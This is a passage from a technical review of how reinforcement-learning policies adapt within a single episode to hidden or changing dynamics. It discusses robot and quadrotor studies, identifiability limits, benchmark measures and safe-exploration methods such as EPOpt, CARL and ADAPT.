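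These results are impressive for a robot without a camera, but five trials are too few to establish a success rate precisely. Four successes in five give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 28 to 99 per cent. In the hardware tests, the researchers compared their method only with the manufacturer's controller and with their own policy minus its adaptation network. They left out the average policy to avoid damaging the robot. The policy without the adaptation network is a weak baseline, since it did worse than the average policy in simulation.

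In a test on an oily plastic sheet, the robot, with plastic wrapped around its feet, began to slip after about two seconds. Two of the eight numbers in the estimate changed, the motors pushed harder and the robot recovered its normal rhythm. The two numbers stayed at their new values while the surface remained slippery. The robot crossed the patch in 90 per cent of runs. Sudden drops and rocks that blocked several legs at once still made it fall, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that it needs vision to detect obstacles before touching them.

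### One policy for ten quadrotors

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, applied imitation to quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers. They first tried to train one recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning, as in RL², but saw no sign of convergence. They then trained 1,000 separate teachers, each on a simulated quadrotor with its own mass, size, motor delays and thrust. Each teacher flies only one aircraft, so it can learn that aircraft's dynamics without having to identify them. The teachers also receive information that a real aircraft can't measure, such as the exact speed of each motor.

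A single student then learned to reproduce the teachers' motor commands. Its inputs don't identify the aircraft, so it has to infer the relevant properties from its observations and earlier commands. After a short warm-up, the student flew the simulated aircraft while the appropriate teacher supplied the correct command at each moment. The student has only 2,084 weights and a hidden state of 16 numbers, small enough to run on the processor of a 32-gram aircraft. Training on one laptop took about 34 hours for the teachers and two for the student.

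The researchers flew the student on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. They report tracking errors instead of success rates. The average error was 11 centimetres on a figure-eight flown in 10 seconds and 20 centimetres on one flown in 5.5 seconds. On the small Crazyflie, the student's error on the faster course was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for an earlier policy trained specifically for that aircraft.

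Their most relevant test for the single-episode constraint started the policy in mid-air. A pilot accelerated a quadrotor to 4.5 metres per second, then handed control to the policy, whose memory was blank. The policy had to learn how the aircraft responded before it crashed, and it brought the quadrotor under control. In other tests, the policy recovered after a blow from below tilted the aircraft by more than 90 degrees, and it flew with a mixture of two- and three-bladed propellers, although every simulated aircraft had four identical propellers.

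Eschmann and colleagues tested whether the student's memory, a set of 16 hidden numbers, contains the aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio, which measures how strongly it can lift relative to its weight. A linear formula using those numbers explained 95 per cent of the variation in the ratio on new simulated flights. The prediction quickly reached the right range and kept improving during the flight. This shows that the memory contains the ratio, but not that the policy uses it.

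Other observations suggest that it does. When someone rested a tool on a hovering quadrotor, the aircraft returned to its original height. A policy that produced extra thrust only in proportion to the height error would have stayed below its target, because lasting extra thrust would require a lasting error. However, the student also receives its previous motor command as an input, which a policy without memory could use to build up thrust step by step. The real flights didn't include such a policy. Eschmann and colleagues mention that another group used a single policy without memory to race two quadrotors with thrust-to-weight ratios of about 5.8 and 11, so some variation between aircraft evidently doesn't require adaptation.

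Some of the real quadrotors bobbed slowly up and down. The researchers reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They believe the student relies heavily on changes in velocity to infer the effect of its commands, so a late reading distorts its estimate. In a different simulator, the student also flew an aircraft with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, more than twice the training maximum of 5. The aircraft remained stable but made large height errors, which disappeared when the researchers limited its thrust to the training range.

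### What an oracle can't teach

Imitation is more reliable than training a memory through rewards alone because the student is shown the teacher's action at every step. But that action is correct only for a policy that knows the dynamics. A student that minimises its squared distance from the teacher's action does best by averaging what the teachers would do across all the instances that fit the history so far. Until it can tell those instances apart, it has the same problem as an average policy. If the averaged action reveals nothing about the dynamics, the student learns nothing and repeats it.

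In the dosing problem with a separate test, the oracle is given the patient's type and never uses the test. A student that imitates it never tests either and scores 0 on average, while a policy trained for return could learn to test first and score 9. Imitation can also make a policy too risky. When a wrong first dose is fatal, the best policy gives the safe drug throughout. The oracle never gives the safe drug, because another drug is always better once the patient's type is known. The student therefore has no example of the safe drug to copy, and it picks between the two risky drugs at even odds.

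Rapid Motor Adaptation has a similar weakness. Its walking policy trains only with the true $z$, so it never has to act under uncertainty during training, while SEPT's control policy at least trains on estimates.

This flaw has caused few visible problems on robots because ordinary movement is informative. A quadrotor has to use its motors to stay in the air, and every command shows how strongly they respond. A walking robot tests the ground with each step. But in medicine, the most informative action may be one that a fully informed doctor would never take, such as a small trial dose. Training for return is then the safer choice if a designer can make it work.

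### Making better use of the estimate

In a recent study of simulated humanoids, Grigsby and colleagues use an approach they call latent context learning, in which a network produces a new dynamics estimate from the history at every step. The network learns to predict which action led from one state to the next and an encoded version of the next observation. The researchers delay the actions in its input so that it can't copy the action it has to predict. The policy receives the current estimate as part of its state, so it doesn't need a long memory of its own.

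On dynamics outside the range of wind and gravity used in training, the estimate reduced the humanoid's joint-position error from 151.6 to 145.9. This was less than half the percentage improvement it gave within that range. A model trained without any variation had an error of 194.7 on the same unfamiliar dynamics, so varied training reduced the error by 43 points and the estimate reduced it by only another 6.

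The largest gains come when instances need opposite actions. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, compare this to using a laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way. They built simulated tasks in which the controls may be reversed or swapped, and others in which only quantities such as gravity and motor strength vary. The dynamics stay fixed within each episode, so the "discontinuous shifts" in the title occur between instances.

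Their method estimates the dynamics from a short window of recent transitions. A hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for other networks, turns the estimate $\hat z$ into a small set of weights $\omega$. These weights modify the internal signals $x$ of the policy:

$$\tilde x = x + g(x;\omega), \qquad \omega = h(\hat z).$$

When the controls are reversed, the policy must multiply its usual action by −1. A hypernetwork can do this by changing the signs of some weights, but a network that receives $\hat z$ as an extra input has to build the multiplication from additions and thresholds. The researchers prove that such a network can't represent some of these functions exactly.

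The same generated weights also go into a model that predicts the next state, and only this model's prediction errors train the hypernetwork. The policy therefore uses weights that describe the dynamics, and training it on reward can't change them. On a new instance, the hypernetwork itself stays the same and $\omega$ changes only because the hypernetwork's input does, so the method stays within the frozen-weights limit.

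The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 1, combining training instances with new ones inside and outside the training range.

| Policy | All tasks | One rule can work for every instance | Instances need conflicting actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average policy | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| True parameters as an extra input | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| True parameters through generated weights | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
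| Recurrent policy | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Estimate as an extra input | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Estimate through shared generated weights | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The new method scored almost twice as much as the average policy where instances need conflicting actions, but only 0.05 more where one rule can work for all of them. Benad and colleagues note that domain randomisation was enough by itself on a walking robot with varying gravity and motor strength. This is a reason to be cautious about variBAD's result on a similar robot, its only test problem with varying dynamics.

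The new method also beat policies that received the true parameters. Its estimates contained less information about those parameters than the estimates of a simpler version that scored lower, so extra information doesn't explain its advantage. In a task where the mass varied and the controls could be reversed, its estimates for different masses overlapped, while those for normal and reversed controls stayed far apart. The mass hardly affects the right action, so a policy that ignores it loses little and has less irrelevant variation to handle.

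The recurrent policy scored as well as one that received the true parameters as an extra input, so a memory trained through rewards can handle reversed controls too. It used many more weights than the other policies. Benad and colleagues ran all these comparisons in simulation and propose testing robots with worn motors or swapped control channels next. On such a robot, even the best of these policies has to choose its first action before it has any evidence about which way the controls work.

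## When the dynamics cannot be identified in time

A policy can only adapt to differences in dynamics that show up during its own episode. It can tell two instances of an environment apart if they respond differently to the actions it takes, early enough for it to adjust its behavior. Identification can fail when the difference appears too late or only under actions the policy avoids, when the dynamics change partway through the episode, or when they lie outside the training range.

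### What it takes to tell two instances apart

Let $P_z^t$ be the probability distribution over everything a policy observes in its first $t$ steps on instance $z$. If instances $z$ and $z'$ share the same starting states, the divergence between their distributions is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z^t\,\|\,P_{z'}^t\big)=\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_z(\cdot\mid s_k,a_k)\,\|\,T_{z'}(\cdot\mid s_k,a_k)\big)\Big].$$

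Each term compares the two instances at a state and action that the policy reaches. If every term is zero, the two instances produce identical records, and no estimator can do better than use the prior.

When $z$ is a list of continuous quantities, the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much a small change in each of them would alter the probability of the observed transitions. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the covariance of any unbiased estimate is at least $F^{-1}$, so the error is unavoidably large in directions of $z$ with little information. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated this information for the physical parameters of 26 robots and found that it can be concentrated in a few parameters.

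Suppose a robot's acceleration depends on its motor strength $g$ divided by its mass $m$, and each push measures $\log(g/m)$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ pushes, the information about $(\log g, \log m)$ is

$$F=\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues $2n/\sigma^2$ and 0. More pushes sharpen the estimate of the ratio but never separate strength from mass.

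This does no harm if the policy needs only the ratio. Yu and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a four-legged robot on ice moves oddly and the cause might be the ice or worn motors. The cause matters in this case because turning back to firm ground would help only if the problem were the ice.

How early is early enough depends on what the program can do while it waits. Take the ten-dose problem in which one dose of drug A or B reveals the patient's type, and suppose that the response appears only after dose $k$. A program that keeps guessing until then scores $10-k$ on average. It does better to give one trial dose and then the safe drug, worth 0.5 per dose, until the response appears. That plan scores

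$$0+0.5(k-1)+(10-k)=9.5-0.5k,$$

which beats ten safe doses as long as $k$ is below 9.

### Differences that appear late

Some differences in dynamics stay hidden until the task reaches a certain stage. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained robot-arm policies in simulation under physical changes that a camera cannot show. One change was a 35-newton load that pulled on the arm only while it held something, so the arm behaved exactly like a normal one before the grasp.

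One of the policies also predicts what its camera will see next, so the researchers could measure the gap between its predictions and the later observations. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen episode with altered physics would show a larger gap than a randomly chosen normal one. A chance of 0.5 would mean that the gap carried no information. The chance was 0.97 or higher for weakened commands and several other changes that act from the start, but 0.78 to 0.83 for loads that act after the grasp.

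SEPT would finish its probe before the grasp and then treat the arm as unloaded for the rest of the episode. Yang and colleagues list differences in dynamics that appear late in an episode as an open challenge. A method that updates throughout the episode can still detect the load, but only after the robot has committed to the lift. When Zhang and colleagues made objects 100 times heavier without changing their appearance, the same policy's success rate fell from 98.8 to 58.0 per cent. Correcting its commands during the episode raised the rate only to 76.5 per cent. The remaining loss may be due to late evidence, the arm's limited strength, or both.

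### Differences that the policy's actions never reveal

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) calls a change dormant if the policy's observations have the same distribution with and without it. For example, a robot that never uses one of its joints cannot discover that the joint has weakened.

A dormant difference does no harm if the best policy wouldn't use that joint either. It matters if a later part of the task requires the joint, or if the policy would have scored higher by using it all along. The safe drug is an example of the second case, because a program that gives only that drug never learns the patient's type, even though knowing it would double the score.

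Nguyen and Huynh study a program that can run only a limited number of tests before it learns its task. Their method chooses tests by how much each should reduce the expected loss on future tasks, relative to the resources it uses. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the method detected 55.5 per cent of dormant faults, while an adaptation of SEPT detected 6 per cent. On the two-legged Walker2d, the figures were 73.5 and 28 per cent. The adaptation repeated a fixed schedule of tests instead of learning a probe, so these results are weak evidence about SEPT itself.

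Better detection didn't always lead to a much better return. On Ant, finding nine times as many faults raised the return only from 0.966 to 0.973. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the gap in detection was smaller (98.5 against 88.5 per cent of faults), but the gap in return was larger (0.994 against 0.885). Compensating for a fault also requires an estimate of its severity, which Nguyen and Huynh's method gets from the same tests.

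### Dynamics that change during the episode

Bayes' rule for a fixed $z$ gives old and new transitions equal weight. Suppose that during a long course of treatment a patient has given ten more responses pointing to type A than to type B, and then changes to type B. If each response points to the correct type 80 per cent of the time, the program needs about 17 more doses on average just to cancel the old evidence.

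A program that expects changes can move its belief a little way back towards the prior before each update:

$$\tilde b_t(z)=(1-h)\,b_t(z)+h\,b_0(z),$$

where $h$ is the probability of a change at each step, after which a new $z$ comes from the prior. With $h=0.05$, three responses in a row that point to B are enough for the program to switch drugs. The disadvantage is that three misleading responses in a row would also make it switch when the patient hasn't changed.

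A policy that adapts through its memory has to learn something similar in training. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) notes that training usually draws the conditions once per episode and then holds them fixed. It instead varies them within each episode, for example by letting them drift gradually or jump between values. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) trains transformers on sequences that follow one linear process up to an unknown point and another afterwards. It compares them with the best predictor that has the same information, which separates a model's mistakes from delays that no model could avoid. However, its transformers only make predictions, whereas a policy also influences what evidence it gets.

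Run and Ding define the value of a remembered item $c$ by how much it improves the next decision:

$$\nu_t(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_t,a_t\mid C_t)-Q(s_t,a_t\mid C_t\setminus\{c\})\big],$$

where $C_t$ is everything in memory and $Q$ is the expected return from the current state and action. A transition recorded before a change can have a negative value, and its value can become positive again if the old conditions return. A fixed rule to discard old data would therefore sometimes remove the most useful evidence.

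Run and Ding also warn against judging such policies by average return. If the dynamics change at step 90 of 100 and the policy earns nothing afterwards, it may still keep 90 per cent of the possible return. They recommend reporting performance before and after the change, recovery time and how strongly outdated evidence affects the policy.

Even a drop in success after the change can have more than one cause. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) tests a robot policy under three conditions: no change, a change already present when the robot starts an instruction, and the same change arriving after the robot has begun to act. If the success rates were 90, 70 and 50 per cent, the change itself would account for 20 points and its timing for another 20. The timing effect combines several factors, because a robot interrupted midway has made some progress but has less time left.

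Retraining after a change is possible but slow. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) doubled gravity or halved motor strength for a simulated walker controlled by a program that learns a model of its surroundings. A program that kept training on all its stored data never recovered, while one that discarded the data from before the change recovered quickly. A separate detector took up to a few hundred frames to detect the change. Episodes on this benchmark normally last 1,000 steps, so detection alone could take up much of an episode.

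### DynaSEPT

DynaSEPT is Yang and colleagues' own method for handling changing dynamics. Their example is a patient whose response to treatment suddenly changes because two drugs interact. If this happens after SEPT's probe, SEPT keeps using its estimate of how the patient responded before the change.

DynaSEPT has no separate probe policy. A single policy receives the state, the current dynamics estimate and a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 that represents uncertainty. It trains on a weighted reward,

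$$R_{\text{total}}=\eta\,R_{\text{probe}}+(1-\eta)\,R_{\text{task}},\qquad \eta=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{i,\max}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the encoder's standard deviation for component $i$ of the estimate and $\sigma_{i,\max}$ is the largest value so far. $R_{\text{probe}}$ is the same reward that SEPT gives its probe, here calculated over a sliding window of recent steps. At the start $\eta$ is 1, so only probing counts. If the standard deviations fall to a fifth of their maximum, probing accounts for 20 per cent of the weight.

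DynaSEPT did worse than SEPT when the dynamics were fixed. Yang and colleagues expected this because DynaSEPT also needs a full window before it can make its first estimate, and by then SEPT has finished a probe designed to identify the dynamics. DynaSEPT did better than SEPT in a version of 2D navigation where the dynamics switched abruptly at step 10.

That result shows the benefit of updating the estimate, but not necessarily of the weighting. A fairer test would include a version of SEPT that recomputed its estimate from recent steps without changing its reward. The weighting also depends on the encoder becoming less certain after the dynamics change. The encoder's window then contains both old and new transitions, which together may resemble neither set of dynamics, and a neural network can give a wrong estimate with high confidence on such an input. In that case $\eta$ stays low and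 the policy has little incentive to probe when it most needs to.

### Dynamics outside the training range

An encoder always produces an estimate, even for an instance unlike any in training. If it was trained only on robots carrying 0 to 6 kilograms, it may give a robot carrying 12 the same estimate as one carrying 6, or produce a vector that the policy has never received. More transitions don't necessarily help, because the error comes from how the encoder maps them to an estimate.

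Zhang and colleagues compared a method modelled on Rapid Motor Adaptation, which learns to recognise variations seen in training, with their own method, which fits a scale and an offset to the current robot's movements. Across the physical changes they tested, one policy succeeded 33.0 per cent of the time without adaptation, 44.8 per cent with the first method and 69.6 per cent with their own. They built both methods themselves, and a scale and an offset suit many of the changes they tested. Their method would help less with a change of a different form.

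Whether a situation falls outside the range also depends on how the program represents it. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two kinds of world model (models that predict the results of actions) in one room of a grid, then froze the weights and measured prediction errors in other rooms. In one test, they moved the same room 26 or 39 squares to the side without changing its layout or the rules of movement. Models given global coordinates made larger errors the further the room moved, while models given the distances to nearby obstacles were much more stable.

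The distance measurements suited this test particularly well because moving a room doesn't change them. Models that received both kinds of input performed somewhere in between. Mesbah and Wu changed location and layout, not friction or mass, so their experiment doesn't directly test hidden physical parameters. But it shows that a model can fail on dynamics it has already learned because an irrelevant input is unfamiliar.

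### Predictive headroom

Sometimes a dynamics estimate adds little because the current state already reveals the dynamics. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, call the information that remains hidden "predictive headroom". It is the mutual information between $z$ and the next state, given the current state and action:

$$I_d(z;s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{(z,s,a)\sim d}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_z(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\bar T_d(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

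Here $d$ is the distribution of the collected data, and $\bar T_d$ is the best prediction without $z$, an average of the instances' dynamics weighted by how often each instance occurs at that state and action. Headroom is therefore the improvement in one-step prediction from knowing the true $z$. Past transitions can help only by providing information about $z$, so no history encoder can achieve a larger improvement on the same data.

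They measured it in three small simulated tasks. In Wind, a hidden wind may push the program sideways after each move on a grid. In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability. In Attractor, a hidden force pulls a moving point towards one of four corners. The table gives the results in nats, the unit of information based on the natural logarithm.

| Task | Difference across a fixed set of states | Difference at visited states | Headroom |
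|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |

The first two columns use each instance's initial probability regardless of the current state, while the headroom column takes account of what the state reveals.

Headroom can be low because the instances behave alike at the states the program visits. In Resistance, they behave much alike in every state, and in Wind, a program that has reached the downwind wall can't drift any further. But in Wind and Attractor, headroom is low mainly because the state itself is evidence of which instance the program is in. A program that has drifted to the left is probably in a left wind, and a point's velocity reflects the force that has been acting on it.

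Smirnov and colleagues tested this by periodically moving the program to a random state without changing the instance. In Wind, headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411 with resets every 10 steps and to 0.723 with resets every two. In Attractor, resetting position and velocity every 10 steps raised it from 0.112 to 0.473, while resetting only position raised it to 0.143. Much of the evidence was therefore in the velocity. The resets also changed which states the program visited, so they don't completely isolate the effect.

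### Reading benchmark gains

If a dynamics estimate barely improves a method's score, the estimator may be poor, or knowing the dynamics may not help on that benchmark. Smirnov and colleagues propose reporting headroom, meaning how much knowing the dynamics could improve the score, alongside the range of randomised parameters, because widening the range doesn't reliably increase headroom. Likewise, an average policy that does well on varied dynamics may be inferring them from its current state, which is a form of adaptation without memory.

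Their figures are limited evidence about control because the program acted at random, and a trained policy would visit different states. They also measured only one-step predictions, and did not train policies or compare returns.

In the corridor with possibly reversed controls, being able to predict the next move does not guarantee good control. Landing on square −1 reveals that the controls are reversed, so the position there is enough to predict the next move. But a policy without memory still fails because it loses that information when it returns to square 0. Headroom can also be high but have no practical importance if every instance requires the same action.

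Averaging over an episode obscures the start of the episode, which matters most when a policy must adapt within a single episode. In Attractor, every episode begins at rest from a position chosen independently of the corner, so the full 1.006 nats are still hidden at the first step, about nine times the episode average. A benchmark for single-episode adaptation should report headroom at each step and compare an oracle with an average policy to check that the hidden information affects return.

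### Acting on an unreliable estimate

A policy that can't identify its dynamics may still be able to detect that its estimate is poor, most obviously from prediction error. Mesbah and Wu suggest using this error to detect changes, but in their own results, moving a room raised it even though the rules of movement hadn't changed, so a detector could raise a false alarm. Prediction error also misses dormant differences, because the predictions remain correct until the policy uses the affected part.

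Once the estimate is in doubt, the policy can make a smaller correction. Suppose a robot's movement is $g$ times its command. To make the expected squared error in the movement as small as possible, the program should multiply each planned command by

$$c^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}.$$

If $g$ is known to be 0.5, the program doubles its commands. If $g$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, the program multiplies them by $c^*=0.75/0.625=1.2$. Doubling them would send a healthy robot ($g=1$) twice as far as intended. Nguyen and Huynh use this formula for $c^*$ to compensate for weakened motors, and Zhang and colleagues use a more general version.

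In Zhang and colleagues' method, the original policy continues to plan. A second network, trained on the unaltered robot, calculates which command would have produced each observed movement on that robot. The program compares this command with the one it sent to weigh three hypotheses: the robot is unchanged, its response has a new scale and offset, or its response depends on its state, as with a load. The program tests each hypothesis on new movements before fitting it to them, and gives more weight to those that predict better. Evidence loses 40 per cent of its weight with each new batch of commands, so the program can respond to a later change.

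The "unchanged" hypothesis protects the method against adapting to noise. When random disturbances averaged zero, the policy succeeded 58.9 per cent of the time without adaptation. Success fell to 50.9 per cent with only the scale-and-offset hypothesis and to 31.2 per cent with only the state-dependent one. Weighing all three hypotheses raised it to 62.8 per cent. Across five policies and eleven physical changes, the method raised average success from 27.8 to 62.9 per cent, without rewards or changes to the policy's weights. These tests were simulated, and the method assumes that the original plan is still right. It also took four to six batches of commands to recover the true scale, which is too late if the first movement can break something.

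*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) adds a bounded correction to a frozen policy. Without a bound, the correction can oppose the actions that keep the system stable. The bound limits the damage from a bad estimate but may prevent the large correction that a severe fault requires.

A third option is to hand control to something else. Nguyen and Huynh's program predicts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its return on a task and calculates the lower bound

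$$L=\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

If the predictions are well calibrated, the return falls below the bound $L$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The program uses its own policy if $L$ reaches a required minimum and otherwise switches to a fallback. With $\alpha=0.1$, $L$ is three standard deviations below the mean. A predicted return of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02 therefore gives $L=0.89$, so the program would switch to the fallback if the minimum were 0.9.

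Caution can make a program use its fallback far more often with little gain in reliability. In one comparison, Nguyen and Huynh's program updated its estimate of a fault's severity only when a test favoured the existence of that fault. It used the fallback in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for a version that always updated. The share of bounds that proved too high fell only from 29 to 27 per cent, and the average loss relative to the best policy rose slightly. Bounds that fail this often are also a poor basis for entrusting a patient to a policy.

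Handing control to a fallback helps only if the fallback copes better with the same unknown dynamics and can take over in time. A doctor may be able to stop a drug after an unexpected response, but a pilot may have only seconds to learn how a damaged aircraft handles. Shields that block unsafe actions can also fail under the new dynamics if they rely on a model of the old ones.

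## Keeping the system safe before the dynamics are known

A policy has the least information about its instance at the start of the episode, when its actions already count and a mistake may be irreversible. Probing can increase the risk. SEPT rewards its probe only for producing trajectories that the autoencoder explains well, so a first dose that injured every patient in the same predictable way would earn a high reward.

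Smaller probes are safer but take longer. Suppose an action of size $a$ produces a response $ga$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $g$ is unknown. After $n$ such actions, the usual estimate of $g$ has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n a^2}.$$

If the program halves the dose, it needs four times as many doses to reach the same precision. The delay may be worthwhile if harm begins only above a certain dose. If harm grows with the square of the dose, four half-doses do as much damage as one full dose, and the only benefit of halving is the chance to stop early.

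### Expected return and limits on harm

A policy can have a high expected return and still do unacceptable harm. Suppose an aggressive treatment earns 10 points in 98 per cent of patients and kills the other 2 per cent, while a mild treatment earns 8 points in every patient. If a death scores −50, the aggressive treatment has the higher expected return, at 8.8 points. A designer could prevent this choice by setting the penalty for a death above 90. But the penalty needed depends on how good the alternatives are, which the designer may not know in advance. A constraint lets the designer set the acceptable risk directly.

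Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use a constrained hidden-parameter Markov decision process. It adds to the usual model a cost function $C(s,a,s')$, with values between 0 and 1, that measures harm separately from reward. In their robot tasks the cost is 1 if the robot comes too close to an obstacle or leaves a permitted area, and 0 otherwise. The policy should maximise expected return subject to

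$$\xi^\pi(s,z)=\lim_{H\to\infty}\frac1H\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]\le\delta ,$$

where $s$ is the starting state and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable average cost per step.

The constraint applies to each $z$ separately. A 1 per cent limit on the average over all patients would instead allow a treatment that harmed every member of a type making up 1 per cent of the population.

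Constraining the long-run average suits a single episode poorly, because a policy that did harm on each of its first 100 steps and never again would have an average harm of zero. A better constraint would limit the total expected harm over the episode's actual length, or the probability of any harm at all. The second is much stricter if a single violation is fatal. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps, a policy with the same independent risk at each step must keep that risk to about one in 100,000.

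### Training on the worst cases

One safeguard is to train a policy that copes with difficult instances without having to identify them. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) maximises the average return over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of instances, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Each round of training simulates one episode with each of 240 randomly drawn sets of physical parameters, then updates the policy using only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of those episodes. Because each instance gets only one episode, some of the episodes used may reflect bad luck rather than difficult dynamics.

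Training on only the worst episodes from the beginning made learning unstable. The researchers suggest that this training discourages bad behaviour before the policy has found any good behaviour. They therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100. The table shows the resulting returns for a simulated one-legged hopper with varying mass, friction, joint damping and inertia.

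| Share of episodes kept | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Keeping the worst 10 per cent reduced the mean return by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Narrowing this to the worst 5 per cent lowered both.

Rajeswaran and colleagues write that a return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper kept moving without falling. By that standard, the policy trained on all episodes failed in more than a quarter of the tests, while the one trained on the worst 10 per cent of episodes failed in 5 to 10 per cent of them. Training on the worst episodes made failures much less common and reduced the average return only slightly, but it is far from guaranteeing safety.

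The robust policy also coped with a broad range of torso masses when only the other three parameters varied in training, though less well than when mass varied too. After each real episode, a second part of the method adjusts the simulator's parameters to match the real system, so it can't help during the first episode.

EPOpt's main weakness here is that its policy never becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates. It also can't handle instances that need opposite actions, as its failures in 2D navigation showed. Because it guards against low returns, it protects against harm only to the extent that the reward penalizes it.

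### Planning with an ensemble

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, a method whose caution can fade as the program learns. The program trains an ensemble of neural networks in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage. The networks learn to predict the next state on many instances, with no input identifying the instance, so the spread of their predictions reflects how differently an unfamiliar instance might respond.

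On a new instance, the program imagines many possible action sequences and scores the predicted outcomes. One version of CARL ranks each sequence by the worst half of its predicted returns. The other requires catastrophic states to be labelled in training and scores a sequence $A$ as

$$R_\lambda(A)=R(A)-\lambda\,g(A),$$

where $R(A)$ is the average predicted return, $g(A)$ adds up the estimated probability of catastrophe at each step, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The estimated probability is the share of networks that predict a catastrophe with more than a chosen level of confidence.

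For example, suppose a tight turn has a predicted return of 100 and a wide turn 80. If two of five networks predict that the car will hit the kerb at one point in the tight turn, then $g=0.4$. With $\lambda=100$, the tight turn scores 60, so the program takes the wide one. If all five networks predict after later observations that the car will fit, the penalty disappears and the program chooses the tight turn.

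In the driving test, the training cars were 0.05 to 0.1 units wide. At a width of 0.2, only the version with catastrophe labels completed the turn. It drove more slowly and took a wider line, while the other methods hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. On familiar instances, it did slightly worse than planning without caution.

Avoiding low returns was a poor substitute for avoiding catastrophes. On a simulated running robot with a disabled front foot, the version with catastrophe labels reached a return of about 1,400, compared with about 1,200 for ordinary planning and 750 for the version that used only low returns.

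CARL keeps training its networks on the new instance, so it isn't a frozen policy. Its headline scores are the best return from several adaptation episodes, typically ten, but the single-episode constraint allows only one. The learning curves are more relevant because they include the first episode. On the most unfamiliar instances, the version with catastrophe labels began ahead of the other methods in driving and in a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, but not on the running robot.

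The members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction, because they all learned from the same instances. After training on CartPole with pole lengths between 0.4 and 0.8, almost every method had a catastrophe in nearly every episode with poles of 1.5 or longer, and acting cautiously only delayed it.

### Tracking a simulated path

*ADAPT* (Harrison, Garg and colleagues, 2017) treats any difference between the real system and the simulator as a disturbance of limited size, and tries to keep the real system close to a path that worked in simulation. It does not estimate the dynamics or plan for many possible instances.

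At the start of the episode, the program runs a trained policy in the simulator from the real starting state and records the states $\bar s_k$ and actions $\bar a_k$. A controller then uses model predictive control to follow this path. At each step $t$, it chooses the next $N$ or so actions to minimise

$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+N}\left[(s_k-\bar s_k)^\top Q_k(s_k-\bar s_k)+(a_k-\bar a_k)^\top R_k(a_k-\bar a_k)\right],$$

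where the matrices $Q_k$ and $R_k$ set the penalties for departing from the simulated states and actions. It takes the first action, observes the result and solves the problem again. If the original policy works near the limits of its motors or steering, the researchers train it with a restricted range of states and actions, so the controller has some power in reserve for corrections.

They prove that the real path stays within a "tube" around the simulated one if the errors stay within a known bound and their other technical assumptions hold. The real and simulated returns then differ by at most

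$$c\,T\sqrt{e},$$

where $T$ is the episode's length, $e$ is the largest combined error from the disturbance and the controller's model, and $c$ is a constant. The error has to fall to a quarter of its size to halve this bound. The proof also needs a reward that changes gradually. A robot that ends up a centimetre from its simulated path may lose everything if the reward comes only from touching a small button.

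The guarantee needs no observations from the new instance, so it holds from the first step. But Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly ensure that a robot will avoid obstacles. Their theorem defines the tube through the controller's cost and doesn't give the tube's width in space, so nobody can use it to check whether an obstacle lies inside. The error bound is also hard to justify for an unfamiliar patient or a damaged aircraft. If the controls are reversed, every correction pushes the system further from its path.

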